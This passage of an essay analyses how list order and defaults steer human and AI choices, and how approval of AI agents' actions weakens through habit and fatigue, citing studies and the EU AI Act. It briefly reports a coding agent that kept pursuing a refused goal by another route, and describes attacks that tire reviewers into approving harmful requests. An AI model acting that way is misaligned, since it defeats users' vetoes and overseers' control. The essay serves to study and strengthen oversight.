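The move raises E's chance of being chosen from 8% to 40%. Over 1,000 choices, E gains 320, almost half of them from A. With a strict satisficer who never made a mistake, the same move would have raised E's chance from zero to 100%.

Everyone in this example ends up with something acceptable, so users have little reason to complain. An outsider who sees only choices made from one ordering of the list can't detect the steering either, because E will look popular.

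### Search rankings and political opinions

The example assumes that people's standards stay the same whatever order they see. But if the order changes what people read, it may also change what they think. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, tested this with elections. In five randomised experiments, they showed search results about candidates to 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. For some voters, they put pages that favoured one candidate near the top.

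People's preferences moved towards the favoured candidate by 20% or more, and by much more in some demographic groups. The researchers could also disguise the bias so that participants showed no awareness of it. The fifth experiment took place during India's 2014 national election, with eligible voters who had not yet voted.

In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) replicated the effect in three further experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries, and attributed it largely to the order of the results. Epstein's group has since extended the work to search suggestions and to opinions on other subjects, according to the papers listed in Epstein's (2023) written testimony to the US Senate. Two of the original authors also worked on the 2017 replication, so the evidence would be stronger if unconnected teams had found effects of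 similar size.

One objection is that the experiments are unlike real life. Participants read results that the researchers had arranged and gave their opinions soon afterwards. Real voters also hear from friends, opponents and the news, often for months, and a shift after one search may fade before they vote. This objection applies less to the Indian experiment, because its participants were following a real campaign. But they still used the researchers' search results, and the experiment measured their stated preferences rather than their votes.

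Another objection is that the 20% is a relative increase in the favoured candidate's supporters. In a group of 100 people, a rise from 50 supporters to 60 counts as 20%, although it is only 10 percentage points. In an essay for ProMarket, Epstein cites shifts of up to 80% in some groups. Reporting the largest shift among many groups tends to overstate the effect, because chance helps determine which group shows the largest shift.

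A 20% shift among undecided voters would move the overall vote by much less than 20%. Suppose 80% of the electorate uses the internet and a tenth of those people are undecided, with equal numbers leaning each way. Undecided internet users then make up 8% of the electorate, 4% for each candidate. If a biased ranking raised one candidate's support among them by 20%, the split would become 4.8% to 3.2%, a swing in the margin of 1.6 percentage points. That could decide a close race but would not change the result of most others. The calculation also assumes that every undecided internet user sees the biased ranking, that nothing else counteracts it and that the shift lasts until election day.

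The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its largest estimates. In an independent study, Xu, Dash and colleagues also found that an AI summary changed attitudes slightly more when it appeared at the top of a search page than in the middle. Even a modest effect would matter for the veto, because the programmer won't veto storing customer data elsewhere if the first suggestion persuades them that it is harmless.

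### When the ranking serves the chooser

Deferring to a ranking helps people if the ranking reflects what they want. Suppose the shares in the example depend only on position, and option E is worth 8 to the people choosing and the others are worth 5 each. Moving E from last to first raises the average value of their choices from 5.24 to 6.2. If E is worth 5 and the others are worth 8 each, the same move lowers the average from 7.76 to 6.8. The position effect is equally strong in both cases, so the difference comes from the quality of the ranking.

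The best reply to the veto argument is that people often ask an assistant for suggestions because they don't want to compare every option themselves. If the assistant ranks options well, checking that the top one is acceptable gives them most of the benefit of a careful comparison with much less work.

However, the reply depends on whether the ranking serves the person, which their choices don't check. A programmer who accepts the top suggestion and finds that it works learns that it was acceptable, but not whether the third suggestion would have been cheaper to run. A ranking that slightly favours a sponsor can therefore pass the same check as one that serves the programmer. The maker may not know which kind of ranking it has either, if the ranking was trained on uncorrected choices.

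### Approving one action at a time

AI agents often ask a person to approve a single action, such as running a command or deleting a file. This is a ranked list with one option, so there is no position effect, but misses and false acceptances are still possible. The person has no alternative to compare the action with, so their only control is to veto it.

When a person refuses a proposed action, the agent may propose another. The proposals then form a ranked list that the agent reveals one option at a time, and a person who approves the first acceptable action is satisficing. They can't see whether the next proposal would be better. They may also face several versions of the same bad idea, any of which they might mistakenly approve.

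When a person refuses one action, the agent may still pursue the same goal another way. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use coding agents at work. One had refused several requests while debugging with Codex. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, apparently using another method, and the user couldn't tell whether that method was consistent with the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let people distinguish between refusing an action and ruling out a whole approach. A person who refuses to let an agent read a password file may also want to rule out anything else that requires the password.

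### Reviewers who approved more over time

A veto works only if people keep inspecting what they approve. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied whether reviewers become less careful as they get used to AI-written code. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change that someone usually reviews before it is added to a project. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

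The reviewers approved 30.1% of the time in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. Many of the other reviews contained only comments. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change.

The paper also sorts the reviews into ten groups by how many the person had already done:

| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
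| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested further changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The rise to 42.4% may overstate how much individuals changed. If the latest tenth contains the reviews with the highest running numbers, most of them come from the heaviest reviewers, who may have been more lenient from the start. The comparison between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews avoids this problem.

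Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, mainly because reviewers who approved more also commented less. Better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers have less to say about a change that needs no correction, and they would be right to approve more of it. All four main agents were updated during 2025, so the code may have improved, but the study did not measure its quality.

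The controls don't settle the question. One control is the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects, which fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. This suggests that reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient about all code. But the agents may have improved, and developers may have started giving them the easier jobs and keeping the harder ones.

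Another control was meant to separate experience from the passage of time. In that analysis, approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date. But a person's later reviews always have later dates, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. Reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes any time the request spent waiting, so it doesn't show whether people read the code more carefully.

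### How developers handle permission requests

Two surveys asked developers how carefully they check what agents ask to do. After their interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default, so some evidently chose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

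People check some requests more carefully than others. In the same survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, but it works only if the request makes the danger visible, because an unacceptable action that looks routine will get the least scrutiny.

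In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, asking separately about reviewing code and approving actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance. The two checks protect against different problems, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

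Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve actions quickly may run into more problems and so know about more of them. Awareness itself probably doesn't make people careless.

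Both surveys recruited volunteers and relied on what they said about themselves, so the percentages may not describe developers in general. People may also underestimate how often they click without reading. Even so, approvals without reading can quickly weaken a veto. If a person approves a share s of requests without reading and wrongly approves a share a of the bad ones they do read, then

share of bad requests approved = s + (1 − s) × a.

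With s at 20% and a at 2%, the person approves about 22% of bad requests. Even if careful reading reduced a to zero, the person would still approve 20% of them. Both figures assume that bad requests are as likely as good ones to go unread, so they are too high if people notice the dangerous ones.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the latest Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, report that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both build agents, described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in submissions to a US government consultation. They also cite work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to show them harmless-looking summaries. An attacker who can generate many requests may get a harmful one approved because the reviewer has stopped checking carefully.

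A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, but careful readers would produce the same rate if 93% of the requests were fine. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because people may have approved requests when they were tired or trying to meet a deadline. If a tool learned from those approvals to accept similar requests automatically, people could lose their veto over actions that nobody had really considered.

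### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will soon require providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the article in full and discusses how to check whether a system complies.

Article 14 describes automation bias as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Providers must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of this tendency, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. A ranked list of job applicants would be a typical example. The overseers must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system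 safely.

The powers to disregard, override and stop are mostly forms of veto. They help a recruiter who notices that the top applicant is unsuitable, but they help less when a recruiter faces five suitable applicants and picks the first, because no single output looks wrong. Article 14 doesn't specifically mention the order of a list or what the system has left off it, although a good understanding of the system's limitations could include both.

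For certain biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. If each would wrongly confirm a lookalike 10% of the time and their errors were independent, both would do so only 1% of the time. In practice, both people can mistake the same resemblance for a match, and the second may defer to the first. Several FBI examiners confirmed the mistaken identification of Brandon Mayfield. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for police, migration, border control and asylum work on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

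These duties don't apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, with different dates for the two classes of high-risk system:

- **Stand-alone systems**, listed in Annex III of the Act, must comply from 2 December 2027. The previous date was 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, this class includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.
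- **Systems built into regulated products**, such as medical devices and machinery, must comply from 2 August 2028.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment also clarifies which systems qualify for a separate grace period under Article 111(2). A coding assistant that suggests sign-in methods would normally fall outside both classes, so Article 14 wouldn't cover the programmer's list.

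### Checklists and planted errors

A regulator could check compliance with a list of questions. Langer and colleagues give three examples of what an auditor might have to confirm: that someone has told the overseers about their tendency to overtrust AI, that the overseers have had adequate training, and that there is a stop button. Using such a checklist takes few resources and would catch an employer who had done nothing.

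It can't show that the oversight works. A recruiter could attend the training, explain automation bias correctly, have access to a stop button and still choose the top-ranked applicant every time. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew about problems with agents were no more careful about approving actions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that having overseers can create an illusion of control, and that the overseers may be blamed for failures they couldn't have prevented.

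Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person has to tell bad outputs from good ones. Testers can measure how well a reviewer does this by planting errors without telling the reviewer which outputs contain them. Suppose a recruiter reviews 200 lists of applicants, and testers have put someone who lacks a required licence at the top of 40 of them. If the recruiter rejects 30 of those 40 applicants, the veto worked 75% of the time. With only 40 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 60% to 86%.

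The test also has to measure how often the recruiter wrongly rejects suitable applicants, because a recruiter who rejected everybody would catch every planted error but make the system useless.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds who supervised a simulated agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve each action separately let through about 40% of the overreach.

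Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group let through about 60% of the overreach, even though the rules would probably have counted as an extra safeguard on a checklist. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them one at a time. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

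Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment doesn't show why the group with rules did worse. The results also can't predict error rates in ordinary use. Overreach made up 39% of the actions, and people who expect problems that often may be more alert than people who rarely see one. But the participants were supervising a simulation and might have taken more care with their own money and files.

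Planted-error tests are also demanding. Langer and colleagues point out that the tests need people who know how to run such studies, that results from one setting may not apply to another, and that someone has to decide when to repeat the tests after a system or its staff changes. They suggest combining checklists with tests, using a test where a checklist doesn't give a clear enough answer. Some errors are also hard to plant because people disagree about what counts as one. A missing licence is easy to define, but whether a ranking is unfair depends on which definition of fairness the testers use.

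Reviewers may be more careful when they know that someone is testing them. Dror and Wertheim avoided this problem by disguising their fingerprint tests as casework, and they found misses that no record of the examiners' training would have revealed.

Planting unacceptable options in a list tests only whether people reject them. A recruiter could reject every unlicensed applicant and still choose among the licensed ones according to their rank. To measure the ranking's influence, testers would have to show the same suitable applicants to different recruiters in different orders. If an applicant's chance of selection rose from 8% in last place to 40% in first, the ranking would be affecting many of the appointments, even if the recruiters had caught every planted error.

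## Changes to the list that reduce these effects

If testers find that recruiters mostly hire whichever suitable applicant comes first, the employer could change the list instead of retraining the recruiters. The simplest change is to shuffle the list. The employer could also change its length, when people see it, or who does the ranking and choosing. These changes address different causes, so one that reduces anchoring may not help someone who stops reading after two lines.

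### Shuffling the list and hiding the scores

Shuffling the list spreads the advantage of first place across the options, so the maker of a coding assistant couldn't sell that place to an identity service. People still start at the top, and many still take the first acceptable option, but those who know about the shuffling have no reason to treat a high place as a sign of quality. Hiding the scores beside the options removes numbers that might act as anchors.

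The National Police of the Netherlands is considering both changes for its fingerprint searches. Its candidate lists already leave out names but still show each candidate's score. In *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, Gibb and Riemen (2023) explain that if the software is accurate and puts 95% of matches at rank 1, examiners may pay less attention to the lower candidates or skip them. They call for more research into whether the changes would help and how they would affect examiners' work. The changes may help little, since Dror and Wertheim found no clear overall effect of a match's position on how often examiners missed it.

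The reliability formula shows how much shuffling could reduce the chance that people pick an acceptable option. Suppose each list has 20 options and only one is acceptable. That option is at rank 1 in 95% of lists, and in the other 5% it is equally likely to be at any other rank. As before, people who reach it miss it 10% of the time. The table shows how often three kinds of reader would pick it.

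| Reader | Ranked list | Shuffled list |
|---|---|---|
| Reads on 97% of the time, accepts 2% of bad options | 88% | 58% |
| Always reads on, accepts 2% of bad options | 89% | 75% |
| Always reads on, accepts 0.1% of bad options | 90% | 89% |

The first reader loses 30 percentage points when the list is shuffled, because an average of nine or ten bad options then come before the good one. The last reader loses almost nothing. This reader is more like a fingerprint examiner, who has to compare every candidate and rarely makes a false identification.

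Shuffling the list may not help much either. Suppose examiners miss 10% of matches at the top and 30% lower down. Only 5% of the matches are lower down, so even if shuffling cut the miss rate there to 10%, it would recover about one match in 100. A one-point rise in misses across the whole list would cancel that gain. The case for shuffling is stronger when the software is less accurate, because more matches are then far from the top.

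Hiding scores also removes useful information about the gaps between them. A top score of 3,000 followed by one of 900 is stronger evidence of a real match than a top score of 1,000 followed by one of 990. The system could hide the scores only until the examiner has recorded a verdict. A similar compromise for a coding assistant would be to shuffle only the suggestions it rates about equally.

### Shorter lists and prediction sets

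Shortening a list helps most clearly when no option is acceptable. Someone who reads everything and accepts 2% of bad options has a 33% chance of accepting one from a list of 20, but only a 10% chance from a list of five. In the formula, shortening doesn't help people who read from the top and give up before the end, because the options below the highest-ranked acceptable one don't affect their chance of reaching it. A shorter list may also leave out the only right answer.

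A prediction set is a list whose length varies so that it contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The usual way to build one is called conformal prediction. For a system that labels photographs, it could work like this:

1. Take 99 photographs with known labels that the system didn't see in training.
2. For each one, subtract the probability that the system gave the correct label from 1. A high result means that the system did badly.
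3. Sort the 99 results from lowest to highest and take the 95th. Suppose it is 0.90.
4. For a new photograph, list every label that would get a result of 0.90 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 10%.

If the new photograph comes from the same source as the others, the result for its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, which puts the correct label on the list. The list has one option when the system gives one label a probability of 92%, and four when it gives four labels 40%, 30%, 18% and 12%.

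Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether prediction sets help people. They randomly assigned 450 paid participants to one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion expressed in a Reddit comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. In each task, some people worked without help, some saw the system's three most likely answers, and some saw a prediction set. Those who saw a list could give an answer that wasn't on it.

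| Task | System's top answer correct | Average length of prediction set | Correct answer in prediction set | Correct answer in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | 94.1% | 95.0% |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 91.8% | 94.4% |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 98.2% | 98.3% |

People with prediction sets were more accurate on all three tasks than people with three options, even though the sets contained the correct answer slightly less often. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4%. They were clearly faster on the names task but not consistently faster across tasks, and people without any help finished the emotion task soonest.

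Cresswell and colleagues attribute the gains to the sets' shorter average length and to the way that length indicates how uncertain the system is. The gains were largest when the set contained a single option, which amounts to a recommendation, so much of the benefit may have come from removing the choice. On two of the tasks, people with prediction sets still did worse than the system would have done alone. On the object task, even people without help did better than the system.

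The sets left out the system's order and probabilities, but people had only about two options to look through, which avoided the main drawback of shuffling. However, people can't tell from a set of two whether the system rated both options equally likely or one much more likely. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use a prediction set is underdefined, and suggests several strategies people might follow.

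### Whether people should be able to leave the list

In Cresswell and colleagues' experiment, people chose from the prediction set about as often as it contained the right answer, but they may not have chosen outside it in the cases where the right answer was missing. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested whether people do better when they have to choose from the set. In the experiment, 2,751 people sorted photographs into 16 categories. In one version people had to choose from the prediction set, and in the other they could select "Other" and pick any category.

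People were more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could also answer "Other", across all the settings that performed reasonably well. Suppose 95 of 100 sets contain the right answer. "Other" can then help in at most five cases but can hurt in the other 95. Someone who uses it to gain two correct answers among the five but loses four among the 95 ends up with two fewer correct answers.

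The restriction also harms people who would have found the right answer alone but can't choose it because the set leaves it out. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) develops a way to cap how often this happens. Using data from two studies with people, it finds a trade-off between accuracy and this kind of harm.

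Designers also have to decide how often the set should contain the right answer. When people must choose from it,

P(correct) = P(set contains the answer) × P(person picks it from the set).

Shorter sets can help people choose correctly more often, even if the sets contain the answer less often. Suppose long sets contain the answer 95% of the time, and people pick it 80% of the time when it is there. They will be right 76% of the time. If shorter sets contain the answer 90% of the time, and people pick it 90% of the time when it is there, they will be right 81% of the time.

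Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's method finds a good rate by trying different ones while people work. It assumes that a person who picks the right answer from a long set would also have picked it from any shorter set that contained it. The method can then use one response to infer how the person would have done with several other lengths. No experiment can confirm the assumption for an individual choice, because a person can't make the same choice afresh with a different set. On average, though, people were more accurate with smaller sets, except when the photographs were very easy.

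Prediction sets would be hard to use for a coding assistant's suggestions. The assistant's maker would need past projects with known right answers, but the right choice of sign-in method, for example, depends on details such as the company's rule about customer data. The maker could treat the options programmers picked as the right answers, but those picks reflect position and the "Recommended" label. In 95% of cases, the resulting set would contain the option programmers tend to accept, whether or not it suits them. Removing "Other" would also be a mistake here, because nobody has measured how often the list contains an acceptable option.

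### Judging before seeing the suggestions

People can also form a judgement before they see any suggestions, which should weaken anchoring. Dutch fingerprint examiners must finish analysing a crime-scene print before the system shows them a possible match. According to Gibb and Riemen, examiners otherwise tend to work backwards from the clearer database print, and may see features in the crime-scene print that aren't there.

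When an examiner finds a match, two others check it. Each analyses the crime-scene print independently, then compares it with the one candidate the earlier examiner chose. Rank can't influence them directly because they aren't working from the list, although they may guess that a colleague thought the prints matched. If the two disagree, three more examiners may join the case. A case that goes through every stage needs eight examiners, and if they still can't agree, the most cautious conclusion stands.

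Gibb and Riemen describe a working practice, and the police force is among the paper's affiliations, so their paper is weak evidence that the practice prevents errors. The shopping experiment offers some indirect support. An AI summary moved people's opinions less than half as far when they had already read the customer reviews and rated the product. But reading the reviews may have caused the smaller shift, and rating the product may have added nothing.

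Before seeing any suggestions, a programmer could write down the requirement that customer data must stay on the company's servers. The first description would then be less likely to steer their attention towards upkeep. If the assistant could read the requirement, it could also drop the outside identity service from the list. A minute of writing is worthwhile for a decision about sign-in, but not for every small question an agent asks. People who find the step tedious may type anything to get past it, so a test should record time and satisfaction as well as errors. Writing down a view can also create a new anchor, because people may defend their first idea against a better suggestion.

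### Requiring an active choice

If no option is preselected, people have to choose one themselves. This removes the advantage of being the default, but the order of the list and any "Recommended" label can still influence them.

If the average default effect applies, removing preselection from an option that 60% of people would choose anyway would change about 24 choices in 100. Those 24 people will choose better without the default if they know about the rule on customer data, but they may choose worse if they don't understand the options.

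Active choice also takes time, and a coding agent's job can stall for hours if the user forgets to answer a question. Frequent questions annoy people, and someone who is tired of them may press 1 just to continue. The top option then gets much the same advantage that the default had.

Making people choose doesn't ensure that they understand the options. In an experiment with recommendation algorithms, participants used a slider with no default to say which algorithm they wanted, and their answers had little to do with how much each one helped them.

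### Letting people choose the ranking

If a platform's ranking serves the platform's interests, one remedy is to let users replace it with another ranking. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues have called services that provide these replacements "middleware". People would still favour the top option, but that option could be a better one. This works only if users can tell a good ranking from a bad one.

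Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested this with 284 people in the United States. Each round offered ten lotteries with possible prizes of $0, $5 and $10. Schleef first measured how participants felt about risk, then used their answers to select and order the lotteries. One algorithm ranked the lotteries only by their value to the participant, while the other also favoured lotteries that cost the platform less. Participants did ten rounds with each algorithm and knew them only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2".

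People took the top lottery 44.6% of the time when the ranking served only them and 21.3% of the time when it also served the platform. With the platform's ranking, they chose options about two places lower on average. This protected them only partly, because the lotteries they chose were still worth about $0.57 less to them per round. They took about 18 seconds to choose with either ranking.

Participants then received $1, which they could keep or spend to raise their chance of getting a particular algorithm for ten more rounds. The chance started at 50%, and each extra percentage point cost 2 cents. On average, they spent 14 cents in favour of the better algorithm, which raised its chance to 57%.

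Even this was more than the improvement was worth in money, so nobody could expect to profit from paying. Only one of the ten final rounds could count towards the payment, so if the better ranking was worth $0.57 in that round, seven extra percentage points were worth about 4 cents. People who gained more from the better ranking also didn't clearly pay more for it. Their gains, the time they saved and the order in which they saw the algorithms together explained only about 3% of the variation in what they paid.

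Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the price was so high that people who cared only about the money had reason to pay nothing, whether they gained a little or a lot from the better ranking. Paying could still make sense for someone who found its lists quicker or less tiring to choose from. Participants also had no description of either algorithm, and they might have chosen more sensibly if one had been labelled as favouring lotteries that were cheap for the platform.

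### Handing the choice to another AI

Having an AI agent search the list instead of a person may reduce position effects without removing them. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared human shoppers with AI agents based on five language models, using field data on people and 7,000 agent sessions. The agents searched more of the list than people did. Like people, they were less likely to inspect products lower in the list, but the effect was smaller.

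The agents were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list, but people showed no such pattern. This resembles the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models make poorer use of information in the middle of a long text. Position affected which product the agents chose mainly when the models were set to do less reasoning. More reasoning reduced the penalty for middle positions in every model that showed one, so a user can weaken the effect by paying for more computation.

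In the song experiment in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, most of the 13 models chose about equally often from every position when the titles were in random order, although Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly preferred early titles. People in the 2006 experiment that the paper used for comparison favoured early songs far more. This gap can't be attributed entirely to a difference between people and models, because the people could stop whenever they liked, while each model had to pick exactly four titles. The people also listened to different songs.

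*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found large position effects in AI shopping agents. The effects varied between models, and changing the interface didn't easily remove them. Agents' choices could also shift when a company upgraded its model. The paper suggests publishing each model's position biases so that developers can compare them.

List length also matters. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave language models questions with one right answer among 5 to 160 options. As the lists grew, accuracy fell and the models increasingly favoured early options. A right answer near the end was less likely to displace an early favourite, so the models missed it more often. Adding irrelevant text without adding options didn't produce the same decline, so text length can't be the whole explanation. Most of the models were small open ones, but a strong commercial model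 also became less accurate with longer lists.

Accuracy improved when the model chose from small groups of options and then chose among the winners. It also improved when the model saw the whole list in several shuffled orders and its answers were combined. With 160 options, each change raised the accuracy of the small model Llama 3.1 8B by about 20 percentage points on both general-knowledge questions and medical records. The gain from splitting also shows that the model fails Rubinstein and Salant's test of consistency, since a consistent chooser would pick the same option whether or not the list was split.

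Both methods require more computation, but they are much easier to use with a model than with a person, who would remember the first order and soon lose patience. If a model picks the library in 18 of 20 shuffled orders, position probably isn't the reason.

The model could still make the same mistake in all 20 orders. If nobody has told it the rule about customer data, it may choose the outside identity service every time. A second model from the same maker may share the first one's preferences, so their agreement is weak evidence that the choice is right. The programmer could tell the second model about the rule and have it check all four options, then choose among the ones that pass.
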